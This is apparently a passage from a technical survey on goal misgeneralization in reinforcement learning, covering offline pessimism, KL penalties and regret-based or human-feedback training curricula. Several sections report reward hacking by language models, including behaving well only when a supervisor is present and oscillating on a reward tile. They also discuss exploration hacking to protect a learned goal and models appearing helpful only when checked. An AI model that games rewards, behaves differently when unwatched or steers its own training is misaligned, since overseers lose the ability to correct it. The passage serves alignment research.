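The agent therefore looks for the highest recorded reward among policies that stay in the data support for the whole episode. It comes closer to solving this problem as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The proof assumes that at least one policy can stay in the support, and does not cover how hard such a policy is to find.

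The constraint makes the agent account for states many steps ahead. An imitator in the lava grid takes only recorded actions but still ends up in a state from which the data contain no way forward. A pessimistic agent avoids the earlier actions that lead to that state.

The quality of the final policy depends on which policies meet the constraint. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if, for any wrong reward in a given class, every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem with that reward also earns close to the best true return. They conclude that offline learning is "doubly robust", meaning that it finds a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias. Both cases assume that the data cover everything the best policy does.

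### Protection from a wrong reward, resistance to a right one

This insensitivity to reward can make an agent safer. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay in them, the agent will very probably stay in them too, whatever its reward. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark, after deleting every record with a safety cost. ATAC and PSPI, which have no special safety mechanism, generally performed about as well as the best specialised methods. They failed badly on four circling tasks, with safety costs about two to six times the limit. Li and colleagues also see a benefit in fields such as medicine, where an agent could learn from good examples without anyone harming patients to produce bad ones.

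The same mechanism could preserve a proxy goal. Suppose a dataset of CoinRun recordings includes levels with displaced coins, but every recorded player ran right and passed them by. The designers label the data correctly, with a reward of 10 for each coin the players touched. The dataset therefore has no label for touching a displaced coin, so a pessimistic agent gives the detour the lowest possible value and learns to run right. It would learn the same thing if every reward were zero, so the designers could not redirect it by improving the labels.

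Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset may conflict with what the user wants, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They add that an agent may pick up gender or racial biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward would not easily remove them. Their experiments did not test these warnings because they concentrated on datasets whose bias was helpful.

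The warning applies mainly to datasets in which the better behaviour is missing or very rare. When the data contain enough of it, a correct reward changes what the agent learns. One D4RL dataset mixes recordings of a mediocre agent and an expert agent controlling a running robot called the half-cheetah. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so staying in the data favours neither agent. ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones. Designers who want to correct a goal offline should therefore check whether their dataset contains distinguishing situations in which somebody took the revealing action.

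### What wider coverage changes

Li and colleagues found that adding more varied recordings gives the agent more policies that stay within the data. The best of these policies improves, but the worst also gets worse, so the agent depends more on the reward to choose between them.

Two rows of the hopper table illustrate this. The data from the partly trained agent are fairly uniform, while the data from its whole training history contain many kinds of behaviour. With the true reward and the falls removed, ATAC scored 88.1 on the uniform data and 99.4 on the varied data. With the negated reward, it scored 91.5 on the uniform data and only 48.1 on the varied data. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including average quality, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

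When the reward is reliable, designers have good reason to widen the data, because an agent can only replace a proxy goal with behaviour that the data contain. The choice is harder when they doubt the reward in unusual situations. An agent trained on many displaced coins with wrong reward labels would learn to respond to them wrongly, while one trained on narrow data would keep running to the right. Li and colleagues suggest deliberately using narrow coverage to steer an agent whose reward is imperfect. That works only if the narrow data already show the intended goal and not just a proxy for it.

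### The KL penalty in language models

Companies that fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often use a similar restriction, although the model does produce new responses during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as

maximise mean[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward, and π_ref is a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). A response costs a lot if the new model produces it often and the reference model almost never would. The textbook explains the purpose of the penalty in the same terms as the case for pessimism: without it, the model may exploit errors in a learned reward.

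The penalty limits how far training can go. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, works out the best possible policy for rewards of 0 or 1. If the reference model succeeds on a prompt with probability q, the optimum succeeds with probability

p = e^(1/β) q / (1 − q + e^(1/β) q).

The trained model never produces anything that the reference model could not, and no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. At β = 0.5, this factor is 7.4, so a success rate of 0.1% rises to 0.7%. With a weaker penalty, at β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the same success rate rises to 96%.

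Sampling sets a separate limit, because the model can learn from a response only after producing it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses the standard measure of coverage,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000, 32 attempts give a chance of about 3%. For one in a million, the chance is 0.003%, and the model will almost certainly receive no reward for it, whatever β is.

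Experiments suggest that a KL penalty does more to preserve coverage than to extend it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trained models to prove theorems with GRPO, a common on-policy algorithm. Training reduced the share of theorems that the model could prove given many attempts. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.1 stopped this decline but brought no substantial gain over the original model, probably because the updates still did not make the model's rarer correct proofs more likely.

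*UpSkill* (2026) shows that coverage can grow under a strong penalty if the model is rewarded for variety. It trained three models with β at 1, a reward for distinct kinds of answers and no reward for correct ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, coverage rose from 86.0% to 90.0%, from 90.4% to 92.8% and from 70.4% to 71.2%. Success on a single attempt changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Coverage grew by a similar amount without the penalty, so the penalty did little to limit exploration in this case.

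A restriction that preserves old behaviour may help with later correction. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training on one objective can make the successes needed for the next objective too rare to sample. In one model trained by reinforcement learning, single-attempt success at following instructions rose by 6.5%, but the best result in 32 attempts fell by 9.8%. A penalty that preserves rare responses could counter such losses.

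But the KL penalty also preserves unwanted responses. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that under this penalty, a fully trained model has to give up some average return to make bad outputs even rarer. If the reference model already pursues a proxy goal, the penalty makes that goal harder to train away. Some designers vary the penalty for this kind of reason. *ExpLang* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, turns it off while the model explores and back on while the model refines what it has found.

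### When new trials begin

Designers often train an agent offline and then let it improve through new trials. During these trials, the agent can gather evidence that its dataset lacked, but its pessimism from offline training may keep it from doing so.

In the example with options A and B, A scores 0.7 after the penalty and B scores 0.5. If the designers keep the penalty and the agent always picks the higher score, it will never try B again. The gap between the scores grows, because each new trial of A shrinks A's penalty. If the agent picks at random 5% of the time, it tries B in about 1 choice in 40. With the averages unchanged, B's score overtakes A's after about 530 choices. If the designers drop the penalty when the new trials begin, the agent switches to B at once.

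Dropping the pessimism brings back the original danger, since the agent will also try actions that look good only because the data on them are poor. On a real machine, this may cause accidents. A pessimistic agent can avoid choosing between pessimism and this danger only if it gets the evidence another way, for instance from a mentor (a person or trusted policy that acts in its place).

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a penalty can continue to restrict an agent after its designers discard the old dataset. If they keep using the offline algorithm, it penalises whatever is missing from the new data. The agent's own policy collects those data, so the penalty keeps the agent near the places it already visits.

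Li, Ni and colleagues compared methods in 63 settings with simulated robots. Methods that preserved the offline-trained policy did better in 24 of the 32 settings where that policy clearly outperformed its dataset. Methods that relied on the old data did better in 19 of the 23 settings where the policy performed clearly worse than the dataset. The researchers recommend that designers compare the average returns of the policy and the dataset, and preserve whichever is stronger.

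This advice could mislead the designers of an agent with a proxy goal. In the example with 1,000 CoinRun levels, an agent that runs to the right averages 9.8 out of 10, so its policy looks worth preserving. The designers cannot tell from the average return that the agent ignores displaced coins.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that an offline-trained critic, the component that estimates returns, can slow later learning even when the algorithm has no explicit penalty. They think this happens because most recorded attempts end in failure, so low returns spread backwards through the estimates. In a task where a simulated robot arm has to swap the positions of three cubes, the offline-trained critic's estimates stayed low throughout the new trials, while a fresh critic's estimates rose quickly.

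One remedy for the critic's low estimates is to pretrain the policy by imitation alone, then train a new critic briefly on the old data before the new trials begin. On a set of puzzle tasks, one algorithm reached a success rate of about 0.7 this way, compared with less than 0.4 when it kept the old critic. The benefit varied a lot, and on a second benchmark most results were about equal. The two methods also pretrained the policy differently, so the critic's low estimates may not account for the whole difference.

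These tasks had correct rewards and did not involve a proxy goal, so they show only that offline training can delay improvement. If an agent has learned to run right, replacing its critic with a fresh one would remove the low estimate for detours. But the pretrained policy would still determine where the agent goes at first. If that policy had been learned by imitating players who always ran right, the agent would rarely touch a coin that had been moved.

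## When more exploration does not correct the goal

Cost limits, shields and pessimism can keep an agent from finding evidence that would correct its goal, but removing them does not ensure that the agent will find that evidence or learn from it. Agents have kept unwanted habits in experiments where no safety rule restricted them. In some of these experiments the evidence was too weak, and in others the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. An agent may also explore only in ways that serve the goal it has already learned.

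### When the proxy costs too little

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with no safety rule limiting where the agents could go. During training, the cheese appeared in a region around the upper right corner, and the researchers varied the size of this region from 1 to 16. They then tested every agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agents kept relying on the corner until the training region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner had already stopped leading reliably to the cheese during training.

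These agents had plenty of corrective evidence. If the region contains 16 squares, for example, the cheese lies away from the corner in 15 out of 16 mazes. But each mistake reduces the return only slightly. Training used a discount factor of 0.999, so an agent that goes to the corner first and needs 20 extra steps to find the cheese still gets 0.999²⁰, or 98%, of the return. A CoinRun agent that runs past a displaced coin gets nothing, which may be why placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels helped so much.

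Of the four conditions for correcting a goal, only condition 4 fails here. Distinguishing situations occur, the agent reaches the cheese in them, and the reward is correct. The evidence is also frequent, but each piece is too weak to change the policy much.

More exploration would probably not have solved this. The training already included an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varying actions. Moving the cheese further from the corner increased the reward the agent lost through its habit, but more random moves near the corner would not have done so.

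The agents may have needed more training. Heading straight for the cheese always earns slightly more reward than going to the corner first, so a longer run might have removed the habit. The experiment shows only that 200 million steps, the usual length of these training runs, were not enough.

A safety rule can weaken evidence in the same way. If a rule kept the agent close to the corner, the agent would find only nearby cheese, as if the designers had chosen a small region for the cheese. The rule would then be a partial cause of the proxy goal, which in the actual experiment resulted from the choice of training mazes.

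### Language models in small grid games

Exploration can also fail to correct the goal because the reward is wrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid games, each with an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden reward, which scores what the designers want. In some of the games the two rewards deliberately differ, so an agent that does the wrong thing there is a case of reward misspecification, not goal misgeneralization.

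Two of these games matter here:

- In Absent Supervisor, the agent has to reach a goal worth 50, and every move costs 1. A short path crosses a punishment tile and a long path avoids it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is. The tile costs 30 in hidden reward every time, but in observed reward only when the supervisor is present.
- In Boat Race, the agent should drive clockwise around a small track. It gets 3 whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction, and every move costs 1. The hidden reward counts clockwise moves minus anticlockwise ones.

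*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these games into text. A language model receives the grid as characters and chooses one of four moves. The prompt explains which character stands for the agent but leaves out the aim and the rewards. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, in episodes of up to 50 moves. They used GRPO, in which the model here made four attempts from the same starting point and training made the better ones more likely.

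Before training, all four models scored near the minimum on both rewards. Training raised both, but not equally. In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest models ended with a hidden reward near 0 and a much higher observed reward. Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 in observed reward and 10 in hidden reward, while the third stalled. The largest model reached about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward.

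In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, while driving laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao blame failed exploration. In their view, the models are competent enough from the start to find a nearby source of reward, and they settle on it before they discover anything better. The pair tried several remedies:

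- They used prompts that told the model to think about unvisited areas and to question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor the model explored more at first, but once it met the shortcut it settled on the same policy.
- They showed the model its last 10 moves instead of its last 2, so that it could notice repetition. This did not help either.
- They replaced GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same state and so gives credit to single moves. In Absent Supervisor the result was the same.
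- They added an entropy bonus. With a coefficient of 0.01 the models still learned the shortcuts, and with 0.1 they produced incoherent text.

### What the intended behaviour would have earned

If exploration was the problem, the intended behaviour should have earned more observed reward than the shortcut. The published code for the games, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, includes tests with exact scores, which make it possible to check. In Absent Supervisor, the long path takes nine moves and earns 50 − 9 = 41. The short path takes three moves and earns 47, or 17 with the punishment. With a supervisor in half of the episodes, the averages are:

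| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short path | 32 | 17 |
| Always the long path (intended) | 41 | 41 |
| Long path only when supervised | 44 | 29 |

An agent that always takes the short path would gain something from exploring, because it would find that the long path gives a reward of 41 instead of 17 when the supervisor is present. But when the supervisor is absent, the long path gives 6 less than the short one. With more exploration, the agent would therefore learn to behave well only while supervised.

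The largest model may have learned to take the long path only when supervised. An agent that always takes the short path can average an observed reward of only 32, so a model that averages about 40 has probably taken the long path in most of its supervised episodes. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap between observed and hidden reward is narrower at this size, but their approximate figures give a gap of 15 for both the 7-billion and the 14-billion model. An agent that crosses the punishment tile in every unsupervised episode would have this same gap, because half of all episodes are unsupervised and the observed reward leaves out the penalty of 30 in those. The larger model seems to have become better at collecting observed reward without behaving any better when unsupervised.

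Boat Race is an even clearer example. In a lap, the agent makes eight moves and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Eight moves back and forth across one arrow tile also earn 4. DeepMind's tests confirm both scores and show a hidden reward of 8 for the lap and 0 for moving back and forth. Over 50 moves, either behaviour can earn at most 25 in observed reward.

The maximum observed reward is probably about half the 50 that Çağatan and Zhao estimate, so a better explorer could improve only slightly on a score of 22. The demonstration in DeepMind's code that scores 50 lasts for 100 moves, twice as long as their episodes. Their own results also support a maximum of about 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they tested without further training, drove laps almost perfectly and earned a hidden reward of 48.42, but its observed reward was only 24.07.

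If one of the four attempts in a GRPO group had consisted of perfect laps and the other three of perfect back-and-forth moves, all four would have scored 25, so the algorithm would not have favored the laps. Assigning credit to individual moves would not have helped, because going back from an arrow tile and returning to it earns the same reward over two moves as driving on to the next arrow tile.

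Condition 3 therefore fails in both games. In unsupervised episodes of Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward, and in Boat Race both behaviours earn the same reward. Exploring every square of both grids would give an agent no reason to adopt the intended goal.

Older experiments support this reading. Leike and colleagues trained two agents with small neural networks and no prior knowledge, so neither was competent at the start. One agent, Rainbow, began by choosing every move at random and reduced the share of random moves to 1% over 900,000 steps. Both agents still learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent and to move back and forth instead of finishing the boat race. Leike and colleagues point out that faulty rewards do not correct themselves, because they give the agent no incentive to correct them.

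Çağatan and Zhao's explanation fits another of their games better. In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without entering the water, and the best route earns 46. Most of the trained models mistook the water for the goal and headed for it, which ended the episode early and took fewer moves than wandering around. One run of the largest model found the real goal and scored about 45. The reward was correct, and the other runs failed because they did not try the right actions often enough, so better exploration should help.

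Exploration might also matter in Boat Race because the model's early behavior may decide the outcome. Laps and the shortcut earn the same observed reward, so an agent that happened to start with laps would have no reason to stop. Designers can influence this early behavior. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, another untrained model, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. But the improvement came from the instruction, and the observed reward would not help preserve it.

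The training also included a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, but its coefficient of 0.01 was probably too small to explain the shortcuts. In any case, the penalty could not have increased the reward for taking them.

### Exploration that serves the learned goal

Even with a correct reward, an agent may never try the action that would reveal its mistake. Whether it does depends partly on what determines where it explores. Epsilon-greedy exploration inserts random actions by a fixed rule, whatever goal the agent has learned. A CoinRun agent that has learned only the goal of going right will therefore still sometimes jump towards a displaced coin by chance.

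A policy can also learn to explore. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, learned to check the health of a powerful monster because its designers had made that health vary from game to game. Such exploration can be much more efficient than random moves, since the agent looks for information it can use. But the agent's existing goal determines which information is useful to it.

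Suppose an agent trains in small mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, and learns to look for green arrows. The designers then put it in a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places. Learned exploration would make the agent better at searching the maze and finding the arrow. But it would give the agent no reason to try both the arrow and the exit to see which one brings reward, so its goal would not improve.

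Condition 2 fails in this case because the agent could get the corrective evidence but does not take the action that would produce it. A model that understood its own training might deliberately avoid actions whose rewards would change its goal, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking.

Critics of this argument distinguish exploration within an episode from exploration across episodes. A policy can explore during an episode, but in standard algorithms the variety from one episode to the next comes from rules the designers set, such as random actions and entropy bonuses. By default, the learned goal has no control over those rules. On this view, the agent in the maze would still occasionally reach the exit by chance, and training would use the reward it found there.

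This is a good reply when the agent is likely to take the revealing action by chance, but random variation rarely produces a long detour. Suppose an agent has four possible moves and picks one at random 10% of the time. It then has a 2.5% chance of making a particular move that its policy would never choose. The chance of making three such moves in a row is about 1 in 64,000, and the chance of making ten is about 1 in 10¹⁶. Çağatan and Zhao draw a similar lesson from their entropy bonus, which changes single words in the model's output when the model needs to stick with a different route.

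Exploration across episodes also depends indirectly on the policy, because random moves start from wherever the policy has taken the agent. The distinction is even less sharp when an agent keeps learning during deployment, because it may have no separate training episodes and has to decide for itself when gathering information is worthwhile.

Another objection is that an agent could explore its goal as well as its surroundings. If it were unsure whether the arrow or the exit was the real target, it would have a reason to check both. This solves the problem in principle, but an agent already certain about the arrow would have no reason to check. The designers would therefore have to give the agent the right uncertainty, including some probability for the intended goal, and confirm that training had preserved it.

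### Many motives for the same actions

Some researchers extend the argument from a language model's behavior to its motives. A model can be helpful because it aims to help, or because it expects to gain something by appearing helpful. As long as both motives lead to the same answers, the model gets the same reward either way. Trying more answers would show which ones receive the most reward, but not which motive produced them.

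This argument holds even if the reward is accurate and the model explores thoroughly. Suppose a programming task pays 1 for code that passes all the tests. A model could try every possible program and learn exactly which ones pass. It could still write correct programs either because it wants the software to work or because it wants to pass the tests. Condition 1 fails because training contains no situation in which the two motives earn different rewards. If some programs pass the tests without working, the motives call for different actions but still earn the same reward, so condition 3 fails instead.

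Some experiments suggest that the way a training prompt describes cheating affects how a model behaves later. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on tasks where cheating earned reward, and models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests. A prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable changed how far the bad behaviour spread, even when the model cheated just as much in training.

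These results are suggestive at best. The prompt changed the model's instructions as well as any motive it might have had, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of motives. A prompt may also change only what a model writes about its reasons, while something else drives its behaviour. And if training rewards harmful actions strongly enough, a model may learn to describe them in harmless terms.

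A more basic objection is that "motive" may be only a label people attach to patterns of behaviour. If two motives never led to different actions, designers would have no practical reason to care which one a model had. If they do lead to different actions in some situation, training in that situation could separate them.

The objection is sound, but trying more actions in the same tasks will not help if every task rewards both motives equally. Designers need new situations in which the motives call for different actions, and a reward that distinguishes between those actions. These situations may be hard to arrange when one of the motives is to appear helpful, because a model with that motive may behave well whenever it expects to be checked.

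### When a safety constraint is to blame

All of these failures can occur without a safety constraint. The evidence was too weak in the cheese maze (condition 4), and the reward did not favour the intended behaviour in the two faulty grid games (condition 3). An agent that explores only to pursue its own goal may never try the revealing action (condition 2), and tasks that reward two motives equally contain no situation that distinguishes them (condition 1). A safety rule can therefore limit the experience of an agent with a wrong goal without being the reason the goal persists. The rule preserved the goal only if the agent would have corrected it without the rule.

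Designers can often partly check whether lifting the rule would help without training an agent. They can compare the rewards that the intended behaviour and the proxy would earn in the situations the rule forbids, as is possible with the scores for Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. If the intended behaviour earns no more, lifting the rule cannot help, and the designers should repair the reward first. If it earns more, they can train a second agent in a simulator without the rule and see whether it learns the intended goal.

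When the reward is faulty, a constraint may improve behaviour. In Absent Supervisor, the policy that earns the most observed reward averages 44 in observed reward and 29 in hidden reward. A shield that blocked the punishment tile would leave only the long path, which earns 41 in both. In Boat Race, a rule against anticlockwise moves would keep the best possible observed reward at 25 and raise the hidden reward from about 0 to 50.

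These rules would not correct what the agent has learned to pursue. If the designers removed the shield from Absent Supervisor and let the agent keep training, it could discover the shortcut and would get more reward by taking it. Lifting a constraint helps correct a goal only when the reward is right in the states it blocked, the agent visits those states, and the mistake loses enough reward to change the agent's policy.

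## Testing the goal in simulated or imagined situations

Designers can let an agent try dangerous actions in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. A simulated CoinRun agent could jump for a coin above lava thousands of times, fall in on most attempts and still learn how much reward it gets for touching the coin. The designers could lift the safety rule for this stage of training and restore it before deployment.

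However, a simulator can generate far more situations than an agent can train on, and very few of them may be distinguishing situations, so designers need a way to find those. Many real tasks also have no simulator. Designers must then learn a model of the environment from recordings, and the model may be wrong about situations that the recordings don't cover.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

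Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to find distinguishing levels through regret. The regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the average return under the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that runs past a displaced coin has high regret in that level. The designers can measure this without knowing which proxy goal the agent has learned.

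Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Training by minimax expected regret looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad:

minimise over π [ max over θ of G(π, θ) ].

A second algorithm, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's current policy has the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. As the agent improves on these levels, its regret falls and the adversary picks others.

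In the example with 1,000 CoinRun levels, an agent that always goes right has an average regret of 0.2, but its regret is 10 in each of the 20 levels where the coin lies off its route. An ideal adversary would make the agent train on those 20 levels until it collected the coins.

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states what this achieves. Suppose that a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy could reach. Then for every mix of levels that the agent might meet after deployment,

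V(π, deployment) ≥ V*(deployment) − ε,

where V* is the best possible average return. The proof has three steps:

1. The adversary could have picked the deployment mix itself, so the policy's regret there is no higher than its highest regret.
2. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level at once. The lowest possible value of the highest regret is therefore 0.
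3. The policy's highest regret is then at most ε, and so is its regret after deployment.

Under Theorem 1, ordinary training can accept a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. That policy fails this test if it loses more than ε through its mistake in even one level. The guarantee does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels.

The guarantee depends on the adversary finding the worst levels, and the bound loosens in proportion to how far it falls short. The guarantee also covers only the levels the adversary can choose from. If the designers kept a safety rule in the simulator that barred every off-route coin, going right would again have zero regret, as it can under certified exploration.

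An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return can keep choosing levels that nobody can solve, which teach the agent nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training this way can leave a wrong goal in place. An adversary that picks levels with high regret ignores unsolvable levels, because they have zero regret.

### Finding levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate the ideal adversary. One of them, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of levels. In some rounds it draws new random levels and estimates the agent's regret on them without training the agent. In others it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. The levels with the highest estimated regret stay in the store, so a rare level that exposes the agent's mistake can come up repeatedly. But the method can only replay levels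 that random sampling has already found.

The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it has just trained on and estimates the regret on the edited levels. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so they could only produce more distinguishing levels from existing ones.

Both methods need to know the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. A practical estimate of regret is

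highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level − its current average return there.

For comparison, the researchers also calculated regret exactly, using an algorithm that solved each maze.

### Results in three maze games

In each game, a simulated mouse moves through a maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PPO and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. For ordinary training, they drew levels at random from this mix. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

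| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the ordinarily trained agents still did well on the usual levels, but on the other levels they pursued the corner, the dish or the extra keys. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, which lies between these figures.

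Regret-based training usually worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked when these levels made up 1% of the mix, and some worked below that. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits create distinguishing levels, it could prevent the wrong goal even if the original mix contained none.

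In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate of regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when a level has only three chests. If the agent has never done well in a level, its highest past return is low, and so is the estimated regret, however much better another policy could do. The adversary then fails to favour the levels the agent most needs.

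The estimate therefore depends on condition 2, that the agent tries the revealing action. Suppose a CoinRun agent has run past a displaced coin every time. Its highest and current returns in the level are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0. If the agent touched the coin once by chance, the estimate would rise to nearly 10 and the adversary would start to replay the level. Without that touch, the adversary can't distinguish the level from an unsolvable one.

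Exact regret avoids this problem, but calculating it requires knowing the best return in advance, which is easy in a small maze and usually impossible elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return. They also expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing situations that expose a mistake. Their results partly support this. More advanced adversaries generally did better, but in Keys and Chests a more flexible adversary did worse when its estimates were biased.

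### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

All of these experiments had a correct reward in every level. When no such reward exists, a person can supply judgements instead, and a model of the environment can show that person situations that have never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST. It works as follows:

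1. A model learns from recordings how the environment responds to actions.
2. The algorithm uses this model to generate paths, including dangerous ones.
3. A person labels each step of a path as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.
5. The agent acts in the real environment by planning ahead with both models.

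The agent's goal is contained in the reward model, so a person can inspect and correct it before the agent does anything.

ReQueST does not generate its paths at random. It looks for the path τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the path's probability under the environment model and J(τ) measures how informative a label would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J. They favour paths on which several copies of the reward model disagree, paths with a high predicted reward, paths with a low predicted reward, and paths unlike any that the person has labelled. High-reward paths are the most useful for detecting a proxy goal, because they show the person what the reward model currently counts as success. The number λ sets how realistic the paths must be.

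One experiment closely resembles the problem of a coin that is always on the right. The agent had to reach a target on a flat map and avoid a trap. In training it started in the lower left corner, close to the target and far from the trap. In the test it started in the upper right, with the trap in its way. Two comparison methods used labels only for paths the agent had taken in the training environment. Their reward models never learned about the trap, and one of the resulting mistakes was to rate moving up and to the right as good even beyond the target. Their agents ended up in the trap in 75% of tests. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

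This case was easy because a program that knew the true reward played the part of the person, and any pair of coordinates was a valid position to ask about. The method also needed λ to be 0, so that it could place the agent near the trap without finding a realistic route there. In an image-based car-racing game, the opposite setting worked best. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may find unrealistic images hard to judge.

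*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings and 10 hours drawing curves to rate generated clips moment by moment.

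The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent given the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times in training. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors who made mistakes while exploring.

### Newer methods

ReQueST was slow because it had to compute each informative path. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person find the informative situations instead. In their method, DROPJ, the person plays the game inside the learned model and deliberately drives into danger. The program then shows the person pairs of short clips from these sessions. The person picks the better clip and says whether safety was the reason. The reward model gives more weight to choices made for safety.

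In a car-racing game, an ordinary agent spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass, while the DROPJ agent spent none because it trained entirely inside the model. Ten games lasting five minutes in total provided enough clips for DROPJ, whereas with ReQueST's best version the person had to wait about four hours for computations. DROPJ agents also stayed on the road significantly more than agents trained on choices without reasons, but they drove more slowly in bends and earned less reward.

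The figure of zero excludes the 600 recordings that the researchers made in the original game. In some of these, they drove unsafely on purpose to stand in for past accidents. Kazantzidis and colleagues say the data should include such failures, or controlled versions of them, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

Video models provide another source of imagined situations. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after each movement (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). They used an image editor to add new objects or hazards to a scene, then had the robot's policy act in the generated video. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors.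 The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

Some of the videos showed the robot pursuing the wrong target. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, a more familiar object. This may mean only that it did not recognise the brush, but designers could find the behaviour without setting up a physical scene. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked policies fairly accurately but predicted lower success rates. It had trouble simulating contact between objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the results.

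Choromanski and colleagues used the simulator only to test policies. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, trained agents inside a learned model and used prioritised level replay to pick the situations. They built the model from recordings of seven games in Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun. The agents did considerably better on unseen levels than agents trained by earlier methods.

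Their way of choosing situations might still miss a proxy goal. It gives priority to situations in which the agent did better than it expected and ignores results that were worse than expected. If an agent runs past a displaced coin and finds no reward at the wall, it has only done worse than expected, so the situation would get a low score. As with estimated regret, the agent would have to touch the coin by chance before the situation got a high score.

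### What a model learned from safe data leaves out

A learned model predicts danger based on its data. If the recordings don't cover a hazardous region, the model's predictions there are guesses, and the designers cannot check them without taking the risk they wanted to avoid.

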